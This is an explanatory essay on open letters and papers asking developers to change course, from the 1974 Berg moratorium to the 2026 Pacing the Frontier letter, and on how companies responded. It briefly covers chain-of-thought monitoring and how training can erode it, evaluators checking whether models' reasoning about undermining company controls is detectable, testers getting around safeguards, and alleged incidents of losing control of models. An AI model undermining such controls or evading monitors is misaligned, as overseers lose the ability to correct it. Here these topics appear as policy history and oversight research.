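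The moratorium also came with a way to end it. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, seven months after the letter, and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. The NIH's guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, ranging from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks and a shower on leaving. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could amend the guidelines as researchers gained experience, and within a few years the dangers had turned out to be minimal.

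There was also much less money at stake than in AI. In July 1974 no company had a product to protect or investors waiting for one, and a seven-month delay mainly meant that scientists published fewer papers. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method only in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

### The pause letter

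In March 2023, the pause letter's signatories demanded a six-month halt, about as long as the biologists' moratorium. It would cover systems more powerful than GPT-4, start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include all the main developers. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose it. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to check, and could continue other AI research.

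No major laboratory announced a pause. In May Google said it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it said the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. The six months ended in September without any shared rules of the kind the signatories had described.

Even a company that wanted to comply would have struggled to tell which models the request covered. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it, so rivals couldn't compare their planned models with it on either measure. Developers also can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it. The biologists, by contrast, had named specific combinations of DNA, so a scientist could tell before starting an experiment whether it was covered.

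Outsiders also couldn't check whether a company had paused, because a company between large training runs looks the same from outside as one that has paused. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be "for some time". Taken literally, this meant OpenAI might have been doing much of what the signatories wanted, but Altman was describing the company's own schedule and criticised the letter in the same appearance.

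Most of the prominent signatories didn't train frontier models, so they had nothing to stop. Elon Musk was a partial exception. He had helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and registered a new AI company, X.AI, about two weeks before the letter's date. X.AI released its first chatbot in November 2023. Critics accused him of wanting his competitors to pause while he caught up, much as some European biologists had suspected the Americans in 1974. Musk's foundation had also been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which made it easier to dismiss the letter as his project.

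The timing somewhat supports the accusation, but it doesn't establish a motive. Musk had been warning about AI for years, and a real pause would have covered X.AI too. Berg could answer similar suspicions by showing that he had stopped his own experiments and by bringing in people from outside America. Musk, by contrast, started a company that would have to train a model better than GPT-4 to compete.

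Other critics rejected the letter's aims. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models that the letter cited, published a reply. They thought the drafters had concentrated on imagined future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and gathering power. A six-month halt in training would not have addressed those complaints. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose how they built their systems.

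The letter was much more successful at attracting attention, which is what many of its signatories had wanted. In April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law responded with their own letter. They found some of the original letter's statements alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a world summit on AI. In May Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, testified to the US Senate beside Altman, and senators asked about a pause. In a YouGov poll in early April, a clear majority of Americans supported a six-month pause, but the question described the letter, so the result doesn't show how many people had already heard of it.

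It's hard to say how much of this attention the letter caused. ChatGPT was four months old, GPT-4 had just come out, and Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT at the end of March for unrelated reasons. The European politicians did cite the letter as their reason for writing, but for most of the other hearings and meetings that spring, nobody can separate the letter's effect from that of the products.

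### Protection for independent testers

In an open letter in March 2024, a group of researchers asked AI companies to protect independent testing done in good faith. More than 100 people signed it, most of them academics, lawyers and journalists. Companies' terms of service usually forbid users to try to get around a model's safeguards, but safety testers often need to do that to find out whether the safeguards work. A company could therefore close a tester's account or threaten to sue.

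Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had set out the two-part proposal in a paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its models responsibly and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Software companies had long made the same promise to people who look for ordinary security holes. Under a technical safe harbour, an AI company also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts, or at least gives them a fair appeal. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for applicants.

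The signatories were asking others to change and would themselves benefit from the protection. A company that refused would lose little apart from some goodwill. But complying took little effort and was fairly easy to check, because companies publish their terms. Account bans are harder to count, and there is no record of researchers who avoid a topic for fear of losing access.

The closest match in the following two years came through a regulator. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies could sign to show they were following the EU's AI law. Companies that accept its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing private data. These companies also normally can't block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. OpenAI,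 Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

This is close to the wording of the 2024 request, but it covers only evaluators the company has given access to, whereas the signatories wanted protection for anyone working in good faith. Companies also had reasons to sign the code that had little to do with the letter, since the code makes it easier to comply with the law. At most, the letter and the paper gave the code's drafters a ready-made idea.

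Since then, companies have expanded access more for testers they choose than for testers in general. In October 2026, Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish, while those at the upper two don't, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Experts told Reuters that evaluators can't be fully independent while the companies choose them. Uninvited testers avoid this problem, but they still need accounts to use the companies' models.

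### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or software can check that text for signs of bad behaviour. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by about 40 researchers, described this kind of monitoring as an opportunity for safety that developers could easily lose through the way they train and design future models.

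The paper's authors included people at competing companies, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and several researchers at Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed the paper by name. Like Berg and his colleagues, many of the authors worked on the systems in question, and a few were senior enough to decide how their companies trained them.

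"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (2025) recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results when they release the model, and take them into account when deciding how to train and deploy it. The last recommendation is very weak, since a company can consider the results and then ignore them. But it is specific enough for a training team to use, because someone can ask before each change to the training process whether it will make the reasoning harder to read.

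OpenAI cited the paper within a month, in the August 2025 model card (a technical description) for its gpt-oss models. It said that it had joined the position paper and, in line with those concerns, had put no direct pressure on the models' written reasoning during training. No AI company appears to have cited an outside request so directly in the other cases discussed here. In December, OpenAI published 13 tests of how well people can monitor such reasoning.

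Anthropic's experience shows that agreeing with the request isn't enough. In April 2026, when announcing its Claude Mythos Preview model, the company disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that scores its work in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic had meant to keep the two separate. Outsiders would probably not have found this error themselves, so they depend on companies to notice and admit such mistakes.

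Outside evaluators have begun to get more access to AI companies' models. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought that ordinary users often can't see. Apollo Research, another non-profit, explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI agreed in November to let it investigate whether reasoning about undermining the company's controls would be detectable. Neither project shows that the joint paper caused the access, but both make it easier to check whether companies are following the paper's recommendations.

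OpenAI may not have needed much persuading. In March 2025, four months before the joint paper, its researchers published a paper advising developers against training models on the content of their reasoning, and some of those researchers also co-wrote the joint paper. Following the request has also required little sacrifice so far. It would be harder if a company had to give up a cheaper or more capable design because nobody could read its reasoning.

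### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, some of the same scientists published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which considers what might happen as AI systems take over more of the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI systems. Better systems would do more and faster research, which would lead to still better systems. In an intelligence explosion, this loop would compress years of progress into months or less.

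Whether the loop speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so if *r* is below 1, progress slows even with a growing automated workforce. At exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and above 1 it keeps accelerating. Estimates from past progress in three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

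Chan and colleagues caution that this proves little, because the data are limited and the model is simple. Tasks that are hard to automate, training runs that take months, or a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back. Olson's (2026) Axios report, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, covered these doubts under their own heading, so they reached readers who never opened the paper.

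The paper's 22 authors are an unusual group that includes Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that the three company leaders signed in a personal capacity. The paper therefore does not bind their companies, though Pachocki presumably has a large say in how OpenAI automates its research.

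Chan and colleagues addressed their requests to policymakers, as the employees who signed the July 2026 letter had done, and asked nothing of developers directly. But most of the measures would change what developers do. Companies would have to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their models are improving. Outside auditors might work inside the companies, or test systems before company staff could use them. Governments might set safety conditions for continuing development, or limit how much capabilities could grow in a given period. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the research institute where the lead author works, calls this second measure a speed limit. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing down every company except its favourite.

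By early December, developers were doing some of this, though mostly for other reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI had published figures on automated research before the paper came out. Chan and colleagues used those figures as evidence but complained that companies' reporting was incomplete and uneven. In November, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which could help outsiders judge the pace of progress.

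Embedded auditors are the closest match to what the paper asked for, but Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had both promised on 12 September, 16 days before the paper, to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. On 29 September, the six companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announces the company's arrangement with METR, refers to both commitments. The paper may have encouraged the companies to keep their word, but it can't have been the source of Amodei's and Altman's promises.

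The two companies have kept their commitments to different degrees. According to CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto their findings.

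OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem really able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

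OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI had mentioned the Accord and not Altman's promise, and concluded that the programme doesn't meet that promise. That conclusion seems fair, since an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary access. Apollo can at least say publicly what it couldn't examine, so readers of its reports should be able to judge how much the limits mattered.

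Commentators disagree about why OpenAI did even this much. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody had forced it to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes it to political pressure, noting that California sued the company the same week over incidents in which it allegedly lost control of its models. The lawsuit itself probably came too late to matter, since OpenAI can hardly have negotiated with four organisations in a few days. But the company had been under pressure since the summer because of the attack on Hugging Face and the demands for regulation that followed.

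The parts of the paper that would burden developers most have had the least visible effect. No frontier AI company appears to have accepted an outside limit on how fast its models may improve. It's unclear whether the paper influenced Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. Ten weeks is also too short to judge requests that governments would first have to turn into rules.

### Which requests developers followed

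| Request | Signatories' relation to the work | How outsiders could see compliance | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974: defer two types of experiment | Did such experiments themselves | Publications and conference talks | No known violations in seven months |
| Pause letter, 2023: stop training the most capable models for six months | Mostly outside the companies | Hardly at all | No pause |
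| Tester-protection letter, 2024: don't sue or ban good-faith testers | Outside testers and their supporters | Published terms; bans are harder to see | Partial protection through the EU code |
| Joint paper on readable reasoning, July 2025: measure it, report it and consider it | Many trained such models | Company reports and, since 2026, some outside evaluators | OpenAI cited it; Anthropic disclosed a lapse |
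| Joint paper on an intelligence explosion, September 2026: government oversight of automated research | Some company leaders, but mostly outsiders | Company figures and embedded evaluators | Some matching steps, most promised earlier |

Developers complied most fully when the signatories included people who did the work and the request named something specific that developers could stop or check. Berg's letter had both features, the 2025 joint paper had them to a lesser degree, and the pause letter had neither. Being easy to meet wasn't enough to get a request adopted, since protecting testers placed little burden on companies and still came about mainly through a regulator.

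This comparison rests on five cases, one of them from another science and another only ten weeks old. Each request can be described by four yes-or-no features: whether insiders signed it, whether it was narrow, whether compliance required little sacrifice, and whether outsiders could check compliance. These features have 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The Berg letter had all four features to some extent, so nobody can tell which of them mattered, or whether biologists complied simply because they expected the NIH to insist.

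The signatures of insiders could also be a result of agreement rather than its cause. People who do the work tend to sign requests that they are already willing to follow. Berg had held back some of his experiments before he wrote to anyone, and OpenAI's researchers had advised against training on written reasoning before they joined the paper. The protests in 1974 suggest that the Berg letter did change what biologists did, because scientists who disagreed with it stopped their experiments too. No company in the AI cases openly opposed a request from scientists and still followed it.

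## The 2026 Pacing the Frontier letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by employees of AI companies, asked the United States government to help build the means to slow AI down, in case the world needs them later. It did not ask the government to slow AI down, and it asked nothing of the signatories' own companies.

### The request

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, AI might become more capable faster than people can learn to understand or control it. Society may then need time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The letter therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

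The letter doesn't describe the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, mentions that some experts favour something like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other keeps to them. Under that approach, a technical tool might be a way to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model, and a governance tool might be a treaty that settles who can order a slowdown and when.

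Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, gave the fullest defence of building such tools before deciding whether to use them. In a comment beside her signature, she called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and said the world may never need it. But she thought a good system would be very hard to design and that nobody could safely invent one during a crisis.

The distinction between having the tools and using them isn't sharp, because a government that has already negotiated a treaty and trained inspectors could order a slowdown much more easily than one starting from nothing. Supporters want that, but someone who thinks any slowdown would be a mistake has a good reason to oppose the tools too.

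Some journalists missed the distinction. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

### Drafting and circulation

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Employees were passing it around before its release on 28 July. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Bloomberg had reported on the petition during that time. Nobody seems to have published the date of the first draft.

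OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, only a week before the letter's release. If the drafters started in June, the attack may have helped them recruit signatories but can't have given them the idea. In ChinaTalk's September podcast episode *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun misremembered the order, saying that the letter came first and the Hugging Face news shortly afterwards.

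The day after the release, Sam Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reported. He didn't say which words, and it isn't clear whether he meant executives negotiated the text or a few employees suggested edits. If the company did influence the text, that could help explain why it contains no immediate restrictions on companies, but drafters who wanted as many signatures as possible might have left such restrictions out anyway.

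In October, the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government slowdown and used the letter and the Hugging Face attack to carry it out. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. As evidence, the article cites the past jobs, conference talks and political donations of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, and the sources of Encode's funding.

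These ties suggest that the organisers came from an existing network, which is unsurprising because most people who organise letters about AI risk already know each other. The ties don't show that anyone planned the summer's events. The article also wrongly describes the letter as a call to slow AI down.

### Who signed

A copy of the list from the evening of 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous.

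| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Anonymous (approximate) | Trask's estimate of the share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Just under a quarter | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Under a fifth | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Over a third | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | About a fifth | None given |
| Others | 18 | 2% | A few people | None given |

The other employers included Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral and two smaller laboratories, Thinking Machines and Inherent. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) says that all the signatories worked at companies building frontier models. This is nearly right, but one came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Mowshowitz thought xAI was conspicuously missing.

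Google's staff were the most likely to sign anonymously, perhaps because Google hadn't endorsed the letter. Meta's signatories were much more willing to give their names, although Meta hadn't endorsed it either and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly attacked rivals' gloomy talk about AI on the day the letter came out. Meta had only 62 signatories, so the difference could also reflect who happened to hear about the letter.

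The list grew slowly after the first day. It had 1,224 names when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and more than 1,290 when Notebookcheck published *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, which lists OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever as a signatory. The highest count, 1,350, is from a newsletter, sunshinefm's *suddenly everyones discovered stationery*. About 84% of those 1,350 people had signed by the evening of the first day, so the organisers probably did most of their recruiting before the release.

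Andrew Trask, who runs the non-profit OpenMined, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures. Trask searched the website for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn, the professional networking site:

- **Anthropic:** 546 of 5,567, or 9.8%
- **OpenAI:** 350 of 10,473, or 3.3%
- **Google:** 199 of 10,219, or 1.9%

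The LinkedIn totals are the weak part of the estimate because people write their own profiles. Some forget to update them when they leave, and others never make one. Anadolu Ajansı put OpenAI's workforce at roughly 4,500 earlier in the year. Using that figure, the company's share would be 7.8% instead of 3.3%. OpenAI has probably grown since then, so the true share may be between the two.

Trask's denominator for Google seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories came from across Google, including a security officer in its cloud business. Google employs many times more people than DeepMind, so the true share of its staff who signed is far below 1.9%. The numerators may also be slightly too high, because a search for "Anthropic" includes matches in the comments.

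Anthropic probably had the highest share of employees who signed, on any reasonable count. Even there, about nine in ten didn't sign, although their chief executive had and the company supported the letter. They may have disagreed, been on holiday or not wanted their names on a public list. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on them. The names at the top include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines, but not Altman or Demis Hassabis.

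### Reasons in the comments

Seventy of the first-day signatories left a public comment. Many gave several reasons, so another reader might sort some of them differently, but a rough count by main reason looks like this:

| Main reason | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, or the need to coordinate | 23 | Saul Reynolds-Haertle (Anthropic): "We can't do this unless everyone does" |
| General caution, or a particular danger | 15 | Teddy Lee (Anthropic): seat belts and speed limits save lives |
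| Speed of progress | 11 | Ethan Perez (Anthropic): safety teams will meet problems they need more time to solve |
| Support with a stated reservation | 7 | Danny Sawyer (Google): pacing could do more harm than good |
| Having the option to slow down | 6 | Zachary Kenton (Google): extra time would help research on overseeing AI |
| Public control of AI | 4 | Francesca Surraco (Anthropic): voluntary commitments aren't enough |
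| Showing that people agree | 3 | David Clyde (OpenAI): showing broad agreement is a valuable step |
| Link to a longer essay | 1 | Joe Carlsmith (Anthropic) |

Competition was by far the most common reason. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily and was more worried about an arms race with China.

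The seven people with reservations supported the request for different reasons. Sawyer thought that if someone was going to try pacing, it would be better to do it after careful research than in a panic. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace would mean, but supported international cooperation to define it. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing down while competitors advanced. Joshua Achiam and Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, worried about excessive regulation and companies capturing their regulators. Brandon Houghton and Luke Drago feared that a badly designed system would concentrate power.

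Commenters also disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the present pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more research towards safety, not doing less of it. Peter Wildeford's remark that the signatories don't want a pause may be true of most of them, but it is too simple. Clyde said he feared every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

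The comments can't show how common any of these views was. Few signatories commented, and only five of the commenters were anonymous, although anonymous signatories might have had the most to say about their employers. People with a strong fear or an awkward reservation also had more reason to comment than people who simply agreed.

### Criticisms and replies

Nate Soares criticised the text clause by clause. He liked the admission that AI could outrun human control, but thought the drafters had played down the danger almost everywhere else. In the first sentence, for example, they say that AI could create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares objected that experts were arguing about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2–20% or more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

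He also thought that the references to security measures and oversight made the problem look more manageable than it was. Mowshowitz agreed that the drafters had understated the danger, but thought they couldn't have said much more without losing important signatories. Neither man can prove his case, because nobody circulated a stronger version to see who would refuse to sign it.

The request is also vague. Nolan called its language "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the drafters had Washington's unsettled AI politics in mind. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. This is a serious practical problem because a regulator can't hold companies to a pace it can't measure. Song anticipated it when she wrote that any system must rest on measurements of risk and avoid arbitrary thresholds. Such measurements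 don't yet exist in a form that rivals would accept, and developing them would be part of the work the signatories want the government to support.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the signatories were asking the government to do their job for them. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Most signatories can't stop their companies, but Dario Amodei can at least delay a model, and several other signatories run research departments.

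The signatories usually answered that a company that stopped alone would only let its rivals overtake it. Stephanie Chan of Google added that antitrust rules make coordination harder, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. A government could permit such an agreement or impose the same limit on everyone. An OpenAI employee known online as viemccoy, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the letter because it asked the government for something the laboratories couldn't do on their own.

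This argument is a better answer to calls for a complete stop than to calls for smaller steps. A company can publish more about its training runs, move researchers to safety work or wait a few weeks without losing its position. John Schulman of Thinking Machines conceded as much when he commented that he wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

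Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* doubted that the government would help. It argued that the best time to intervene had been before companies spent billions on an arms race, and called the petition a gesture the signatories must know was futile, given the administration's hostility to international collaboration. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signatories had asked for an international effort for this reason. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with, and Michael Thiessen of Google pointed out that China had shown an interest in cooperating on safety. Neither explained how to get the two governments to agree.

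Critics also suspected the companies of wanting to keep out new competitors. The Next Web calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because a limit that slowed everyone equally would leave today's leaders in front. But many employees own shares in their companies, and slower development could make those shares worth less.

The companies had a more immediate interest in predictable rules. According to Nolan, the Trump administration had restricted new models for the previous two months while publishing few rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks because of export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Executives who were already receiving sudden orders might have found an international system with known conditions attractive, even if it did nothing to keep out competitors.

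The hardest objection to answer was that a slowdown could concentrate power, and some of the signatories shared this concern. Drago, who works at Thinking Machines, wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would give a few people control of AI. He signed anyway because he thought a mechanism designed in a crisis would be worse. Houghton warned that if rules applied only to public models, companies might keep their most advanced systems private, where only a few people could use them and nobody independent could examine them. He wanted oversight to cover private development too. That would require inspectors with access to companies' most valuable secrets, which would also give somebody a lot of power.

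### Did the letter move the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter almost immediately. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for tools to pace AI development, including the ability to slow it. OpenAI was a little more cautious, saying it expected that "at some point in the future" progress might be so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google gave Bloomberg a general statement about developing AI safely but did not endorse the letter, and Meta declined to comment to CNN.

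The letter may have influenced the two companies because their leaders saw how many valuable employees were worried. Or the staff may have been saying publicly what their leaders already wanted. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations.

| Date (2026) | Event | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause | Its leaders already agreed with the request |
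| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | Leaders had a separate reason to change their minds |
| 28 July | The letter appears; Anthropic supports it the same day | The company probably knew about it beforehand |
| 29 July | Altman says OpenAI helped shape the language | OpenAI was involved before the release |
| Early September | Jakub Pachocki warns against continuing at maximum speed | A signatory goes further than the letter |
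| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Extends the June position; the letter may have helped |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Government involvement, but a different measure |
| By early December | Amodei publishes a second essay; Anthropic delays a training run | More specific proposals and some voluntary slowing |

For Anthropic, the second explanation is much stronger. The company had said in June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Amodei and several other co-founders then signed the letter, which made almost the same argument. It can't have persuaded them of a position they had already published, but it could have made that position easier to defend, since Amodei could now point to hundreds of people at rival companies who agreed with him.

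OpenAI's case is less clear. Axios describes Altman as a leading proponent of accelerating AI, so his support for pacing was more surprising. In a podcast interview that CNN dates to the day the letter came out, he said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. He can't have been reacting to the public response. He may have known about the letter from its circulation inside OpenAI, but the attack on Hugging Face had also shaken him. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

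The attack also explains OpenAI's pause better than the letter does. According to Nolan, OpenAI said it had deactivated the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached a risk level at which the company had already promised to stop development until it had better controls. Axios reported in September that the attack had prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier model work.

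Google and Meta are a fairer test of whether signatures alone can influence a company, because their leaders hadn't endorsed the letter. Meta's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety both signed, but neither company publicly supported the letter at the time. Fewer of their employees had signed than at Anthropic or OpenAI, so the pressure was also weaker. According to The Next Web, Zuckerberg told The New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", which suggests that his chief scientist's signature hadn't persuaded him.

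The letter may have had more influence on what people felt able to propose. In early September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) In July he had signed a request to prepare for a possible slowdown, and now he was saying that one would be needed soon. By then he had also seen the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so the letter is only one possible reason for the change.

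Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. Its title echoes the letter's, but he went further than the letter's request. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators without waiting for a law. According to ChinaTalk's introduction, President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic came four days before the essay, so Amodei may have been responding to that as much as to a petition from July.

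In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies voluntarily promised Trump that they would strengthen their internal controls and work with outside auditors or evaluators. The promises covered how each company manages its own risks, and the main ones do not limit how fast a company can develop AI. The letter's signatories had asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the whole frontier. The accord does not do this, although an auditor might one day help to verify a slowdown.

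According to The Stanford Review, Congressman Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, five days before the letter came out, and cited the Hugging Face attack as the reason. The letter therefore can't have prompted the bill, although Lieu later linked the two. The bill's supporters could still use the letter to show other members of Congress that people inside the companies wanted the government to act.

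Executives have since had to discuss what pacing would involve. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon find out that pacing AI is hard and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method is even harder. Employees at different companies could all sign the July letter because it left the method open.

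By the start of December Amodei had written a sequel with more specific proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles for legislation:

1. Require companies to assess the risks of their models.
2. Require testing and auditing.
3. Give embedded evaluators access like that of employees.
4. Set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving themselves.
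5. Pace the frontier.

The fourth principle resembles the speed limit that Pachocki and other scientists had discussed in their joint September paper. It is far more specific than anything in the July letter, and it might have put off signatories such as Achiam and Moore.

Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That partly supports Sinofsky's criticism, since it shows one company can slow down a little without waiting for Washington. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic probably couldn't wait much longer without considering what OpenAI and Google were doing.
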